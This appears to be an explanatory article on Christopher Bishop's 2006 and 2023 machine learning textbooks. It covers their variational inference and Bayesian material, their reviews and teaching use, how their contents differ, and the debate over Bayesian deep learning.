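The variational method's estimate of the log evidence is always a lower bound, which is an advantage over the Gaussian approximation that Bishop fitted around one peak in the 1995 book. Bishop uses the bound to compare models, for example to choose how many Gaussians a mixture needs. However, the gap between the bound and the log evidence can differ between models, so the model with the higher bound does not always have the higher evidence.

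Much of the chapter derives update rules for particular models by hand, an approach that practitioners later moved away from. Machine learning course notes from the University of Edinburgh (2018) report that stochastic gradient descent, which improves q in many small steps using random parts of the data, had come to dominate variational inference in the previous few years. The notes use the bound's newer name, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), but its derivation is unchanged.

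### What reviewers thought

Most of the published praise is easiest to find in Springer's publicity, which the bookseller Powell's carries. It quotes Radford Neal, whose Monte Carlo methods Bishop had discussed in 1995 and who praised the book's "coherent viewpoint, accurate and extensive coverage, and generally good explanations" in *Technometrics* in 2007. John Maindonald, in the *Journal of Statistical Software*, liked its use of geometric illustration and intuition and thought it would be a good choice for a reading group. Thomas Burr strongly recommended it in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2008 and mentioned its "strong sales record".

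To promote the book, Springer quotes W. R. Howard, who reviewed it for the journal *Kybernetes*, as finding "important material which can be easily followed". Springer left out the start of his sentence, "Although not designed for general reading", and the cut changes the tone.

Josep Lluís Solé, a mathematician at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, wrote in a review for the statistics journal *SORT* that the opening chapters go "from zero to infinity" at high speed. Solé advised readers to take a course in probability and statistics first, although Bishop meant the book to be usable without one. Solé also noted that the mathematics comes second to ideas and intuition. This was deliberate, as Bishop says he put underlying concepts ahead of mathematical rigour.

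Springer overstates the book's novelty in its publicity, calling it the first pattern recognition textbook to present the Bayesian viewpoint and saying that no other books apply graphical models to machine learning. Bishop's own 1995 book has a Bayesian chapter, and Ripley's 1996 textbook has a chapter on belief networks, a kind of graphical model. *PRML Book*, Microsoft's supporting web page, makes the narrower claim that the book was the first machine learning textbook to cover these developments comprehensively.

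The book is a poor guide to who invented what. Bishop says in the preface that he made no attempt at "accurate historical attribution of ideas", and that he often cites recent textbooks and review articles instead of the original papers. This suits students who want a clearer explanation.

### Exercises, slides and a missing companion

Bishop grades the exercises by difficulty, from one star for a few minutes' work to three stars. Many extend the text. In one, readers change the cross-entropy error to allow for training labels that are wrong with a known probability. In a three-star exercise, they show that stopping a network's training early has much the same effect as penalizing large weights. Weights that strongly affect the error settle quickly, while the rest stay near their starting value of zero. After τ steps of size ρ, the effect is like a penalty of strength λ = 1/(ρτ).

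Students working alone want solutions, but many teachers want exercises without public answers so that they can set them in class. Bishop compromised by putting some solutions online and having Springer supply the rest to teachers.

Solé also complained that the book concentrates on principles and does not apply the algorithms to suitable data sets. In the preface, Bishop announced a companion volume for 2008, written with Ian Nabney, that would include Matlab software for most of the algorithms. Solé considered this volume necessary to fill the gap, but it seems never to have appeared. Microsoft lists errata, a two-volume Japanese translation and someone else's Matlab code for many of the algorithms, but no companion. Bishop says he has not tried the code and cannot comment on its quality.

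Springer promised slides for every chapter in its publicity, but Microsoft's page has them for only four of the fourteen: the introduction, probability distributions, linear regression and graphical models. Teachers also got nearly all of the book's figures, which they may reuse for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. The graphical models chapter was available free as a sample, and a copy is among the files of a Temple University course from autumn 2008. Readers can now download the whole book as a free PDF. Microsoft's download page gives no release date for it, but an Edinburgh course page was directing students to the PDF by 2020.

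### How teachers used it

Neal taught from the book before his review came out. On his University of Toronto course page for early 2007, he assigned most of chapters 1 to 7 and warned of a sign error in the chapter on linear classification. The course had its own practical work, for which students received functions in the programming language R, and one assignment used gene expression data. The reading list stopped just before graphical models, so it left out the chapters on two of the developments that Bishop stressed in his preface.

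Ten years later, a course at the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil made a similar selection. Corona (2017), in *Advanced topics in AI-I (CK0146)*, put linear models, neural networks and kernel methods in the core and listed graphical models and mixtures under "the maybes". The slides follow Bishop's opening chapter closely and reproduce its table of polynomial coefficients, including the misprinted "M = 6" heading from the first printing.

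More specialized courses used the later chapters. Gutmann's slides with Bishop's picture of the two divergences come from a course on probabilistic modelling, and a course text at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, refers students to the 2006 book for a detailed discussion of variational inference. These examples show that teachers in several countries used the book over more than a decade, but they are individual cases rather than a sample of syllabuses, so the share of machine learning courses that used it cannot be estimated from them.

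Some teachers recommended the book without organizing their own course around it. The University of Edinburgh's *Books useful for MLPR*, a 2020 reading list, praises a "beautifully-presented overview" of probabilistic machine learning as it stood at publication, but warns that the book may not be a gentle introduction. The course has its own notes so that it can cover newer developments and need not "load everything with probabilities from the start". Bishop starts with probability because it ties the later methods together, but the Edinburgh teachers thought that students could learn some of those methods before they needed probability.

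People studying on their own recommended the book too. In a discussion of the best textbooks on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, one reader preferred it to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* because it was much more clearly based on Bayesian statistics, though "sometimes quite terse". Another, who admitted to not having read Bishop, replied that the books belong to different categories, with only two of Russell and Norvig's chapters overlapping with Bishop's, and recommended Russell and Norvig for planning and symbolic AI. Both books cover graphical models. Mori's *Graphical Models*, a lecture for a course at Simon Fraser University in Canada, is based on Bishop's chapter and borrows some slides from Russell and Norvig.

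## Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts (2023): what was kept and what was dropped

The 2023 book began as an update of the 2006 one. Bishop told Ashley Llorens on Microsoft's podcast *AI Frontiers* that he needed a project during the Covid lockdown of 2020. His son Hugh had just finished a computer science degree at Durham and was about to start a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, so they worked on it together. They soon decided that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers trained on large data sets, needed a new book rather than "a few extra chapters". The work stalled after nearly two years because Hugh had joined Wayve, a London self-driving company, and his father had founded AI for Science. The arrival of ChatGPT persuaded them to finish the book.

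Bishop and Bishop (2024) describe *Deep Learning* as a successor to the 1995 book and a companion to the 2006 one. They reworked the older material that deep learning needs, so readers can start with this book, and left out other topics they still find interesting. The twenty short chapters follow a fixed order, which suits a two-semester course. They also offer a free digital version and worked solutions to every exercise, whereas Bishop reserved some of the 2006 book's solutions for teachers.

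### The contents compared with 2006

| Topic | 2006 book | 2023 book |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks in general | One chapter | Four chapters, including training and regularization |
| Convolutional networks | About two pages | A 38-page chapter |
| Kernel methods | Two chapters, covering Gaussian processes and support vector machines | No chapter |
| Graphical models | One chapter, including the sum-product algorithm | One 32-page chapter on diagrams and independence |
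| Approximate inference | One chapter on variational methods and expectation propagation | Sections on the lower bound, within other chapters |
| Random sampling | One chapter | One chapter |
| Transformers, graph networks, adversarial networks, normalizing flows, diffusion models | Absent | One chapter each |

Bishop and Bishop keep many examples from the earlier books. They open with the noisy sine curve again, and they reuse the car's fuel gauge and the robot arm from 1995. They now introduce Bayes' theorem with medical screening, where the 2006 book used boxes of fruit. The index has no entry for Gaussian processes, expectation propagation or the sum-product algorithm, and only one page reference for support vector machines.

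The book devotes 50 pages to transformers, the networks behind large language models. Each transformer layer updates a word's representation using a weighted mixture of the other words, with weights that depend on the text. Another new chapter covers graph networks, which handle data such as molecules, whose atoms and bonds form a graph. Most of the other new chapters are about generative models, which produce new data such as images.

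### Why the Bayesian material went

In the preface, Bishop and Bishop call the book "almost entirely non-Bayesian". They explain why in a section of about a page in the probability chapter, and the reason is not a change of mind about the theory. They repeat the 2006 book's claim that averaging over parameters avoids over-fitting and refer readers to that book for the details.

They object that modern networks can have billions of parameters, and that "even simple approximations to such integrals are typically infeasible." The Gaussian approximation from the 1995 book, for example, needs a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. A perceptron with 1,021 weights needs about 520,000 distinct numbers. A network with a billion weights needs about 5 × 10¹⁷, which would fill two million terabytes at four bytes each. Practical versions store only part of the matrix and lose some accuracy.

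Bishop and Bishop add the argument that, when computing power is limited and data are plentiful, a large network trained by regularized maximum likelihood will often do better than a much smaller network with a Bayesian treatment. The sine curve example gives this some support, since the ninth-order polynomial fit the curve well once it had 100 data points. The argument is weaker when data are scarce, as they were in most of Bishop's earlier examples.

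### Language models and maximum likelihood

Probability still holds the book together. Bishop told Llorens that it is the "foundational rock" of the subject, and large language models are a good example. A language model gives probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The rules of probability split the probability of a whole sequence into one factor per token, just as they did for the variables in a graphical model:

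p(x₁, …, x_N) = Πₙ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The transformer calculates each factor with a softmax output. Maximizing the likelihood of the training text is then the same as minimizing the cross-entropy error from the 1995 book, summed over the tokens.

Bishop and Bishop use the sentence "I swam across the river to get to the other bank." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is given "I swam across" and assigns "the" a probability of 0.5, then "river" 0.2 and "to" 0.1. The three words have a combined probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, and their error is −ln 0.01 = 0.693 + 1.609 + 2.303 = 4.605. If training raises the probability of "river" to 0.4, the likelihood doubles to 0.02 and the error falls to 3.912.

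The target is always the next token in the text, so people do not need to label the data, a requirement that had limited earlier systems. A transformer can also train on every position in a sequence at once. Shifting the input by one place and setting the attention weights on all later tokens to zero prevents it from copying the answer.

A trained language model generates text by drawing a token from its distribution, adding it to the input and repeating. Always taking the most probable token tends to produce repetitive text, while drawing from the full distribution sometimes produces nonsense. Temperature adjusts this balance by dividing the softmax inputs by a number T. With T = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 change to 0.84 and 0.16.

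Learning a distribution is also closely related to compressing data. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so the three words above take 6.64 bits before the improvement and 5.64 after it. Bishop went further in the podcast and argued that a model has to understand the meaning of a text to predict it as well as possible. The mathematics shows only that better predictions give shorter codes, not that they require understanding.

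### The lower bound in image generators

The 2023 book also keeps variational inference but uses it differently. In 2006 Bishop often used the lower bound on the log evidence to approximate a distribution over a model's parameters. In the 2023 book the unknowns are mostly hidden variables, with one set for each image or other data point, and training finds a single best setting for the network's weights.

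A variational autoencoder generates an image by drawing a short list of random numbers, z, from a Gaussian and passing it through a network called the decoder, with weights w. Maximum likelihood needs the probability of each training image x averaged over every possible z, which is intractable. A second network, the encoder, therefore looks at the image and outputs a Gaussian q(z | x) over the codes that might have produced it. Training adjusts both networks to raise the bound:

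L = ∫ q(z | x) ln p(x | z, w) dz − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the codes let the decoder reconstruct the image. The second is a penalty for codes that differ from the prior p(z). For a single code variable with mean μ and variance σ², and a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). With μ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, it is 0.82. An encoder that ignored the image and always output the prior would have no penalty, so this code is worthwhile only if it improves the first term by more than 0.82. Sometimes training ends with an encoder that ignores the image, a failure called posterior collapse.

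In the car example, the program had to find the best q separately for each observation. An encoder learns to produce q for any image in one step, which makes the method practical for large data sets. Training also needs derivatives with respect to μ and σ, which normally can't be taken through a random draw. Drawing ε from a standard Gaussian and setting z = μ + σε solves this problem. One equation and the boxed algorithm mistakenly have με + σ² instead, although the correct formula appears just before them.

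Diffusion models use the same bound with an encoder that needs no training. It adds a little Gaussian noise to an image over many steps:

zₜ = √(1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁ + √βₜ εₜ

If β were 0.02 at every step, 100 steps would shrink the original image to 36% of its strength and add noise with a variance of 0.87. After enough steps, only noise remains. A network learns to reverse the process, and after some algebra the bound becomes a squared error between the added noise and the network's estimate of it. The trained network can then produce a new image from pure noise. The results are excellent, but generation is slow because the network has to run many times for each image.

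Normalizing flows avoid the bound by using reversible networks, for which the likelihood has an exact formula. Generative adversarial networks are the exception to the book's pattern because they do not maximize a likelihood. Instead, one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones.

### The argument over Bayesian deep learning

Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian methods are worth the effort in large networks. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, a 2024 thesis, agrees with Bishop and Bishop that maximum likelihood scales to big networks and Bayesian inference does not. It adds that priors are hard to choose because nobody knows what an individual weight means, or therefore which values are plausible. The thesis tries to make Bayesian inference practical for large networks with a modern version of MacKay's evidence framework.

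Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues took the other side in a 2024 position paper, arguing that large models need Bayesian deep learning to represent their uncertainty. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, go further and say that random sampling, the approach Radford Neal had championed in the 1990s, is now affordable. Sampling used to cost 10 or 100 times as much as ordinary training. They report that it now takes about as long as the initial training, once that training has found a good starting point. These are some of the results they collected:

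| Network | Parameters sampled | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 11.2 million | Average log probability of the correct label | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Average log probability of the correct label | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | Average log probability of the correct label | −0.56 | −0.31 |
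| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar inputs (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Error on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

Sampling mainly improved the models' probabilities. The vision transformer was right 77% of the time with or without sampling, but the typical probability it gave to the correct label rose from about 0.37 to 0.46. The language model became much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs and slightly worse at predicting English.

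These results suggest that "typically infeasible" is too pessimistic for medium-sized networks. They do not resolve the argument about computing budgets, because each comparison uses the same network with and without sampling. A fair test of Bishop and Bishop's claim would compare the sampled network with a larger ordinary network that uses the same amount of computing. The largest experiment also sampled less than 3% of the model's parameters, and none of the experiments tested open-ended writing.

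A simpler alternative is the deep ensemble, in which researchers train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions. Bishop had suggested something similar in 1995. Sommer and Rügamer call ensembles a strong baseline but accept them as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) also points out that training several large networks takes more time and storage, and that every prediction requires running all of them.

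Another way to cut computing costs is to apply Bayesian inference to only a few parameters. Low-rank adaptation, which Bishop and Bishop explain in their transformer chapter, freezes a trained model and adds a small correction to some of its weight matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 65,536 new parameters. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) applied variational inference to such corrections in a model with 32 billion parameters. The Gaussian approximation ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor. The new method ran, but deep ensembles often scored best on all three of the study's measures.

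More data may also reduce the need for averaging. In theory, the variance of the posterior is inversely proportional to the number of independent observations. But *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) notes that a posterior can become narrow even when the model is wrong, because it concentrates on the best predictor the model allows.

### Reception and rival textbooks

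Springer's page for Bishop and Bishop carries praise from Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Bengio commended the book's "solid anchoring in probability". Springer uses these endorsements to sell the book, and Hinton also wrote the foreword to Christopher Bishop's first book.

Course pages are better evidence, though they show only that teachers recommend the book. In KTH's *Online educational resources about deep learning*, a teacher in Stockholm wrote that it "might be the best option at the moment" to supplement the course. As of July 2026, MIT's graduate machine learning course uses Kevin Murphy's two volumes, *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, as its main textbooks. It lists both the 2006 and 2023 Bishop books only as further reading, so the newer book has evidently not replaced the older one.

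Some Bayesian readers were pleased too. In the study notes *dlfc_notes*, Ma (2024) welcomed the book's attention to generative models because Bayesian statisticians learn to model how data arise.

Bishop and Bishop name Murphy's volumes among the books closest to theirs in level and style. Murphy covers much more, including the Bayesian methods they left out, so his books suit readers who want a reference work. Bishop and Bishop also name *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which is free online but appeared a year before the transformer. The most direct competitor is Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023), which comes with programming notebooks and which the KTH teacher called "very readable".

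Other authors made different choices. Polson and Sokolov (2023) kept Bayesian learning at the front of *Bayes, AI and Deep Learning*, which is based on their courses for business students at Chicago and engineers at George Mason University. *The Little Book of Deep Learning* (2023) is short enough to read on a phone, and readers had downloaded it more than a million times by May 2026, when its author last updated it.

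Springer lists only a first edition of the Bishops' book. The Russian publisher calls its 2025 translation, *Глубокое обучение*, a second edition because it adds the exercise solutions, but it uses the same English text. Bishop and Bishop expected the field to keep changing and chose ideas they thought would last, including the transformer and next-token training, which have lasted so far.

The biggest gap is in what happens after that training. The book was finished in October 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, and has only one paragraph on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. It predates models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and agents that use such models to carry out long tasks with software tools.
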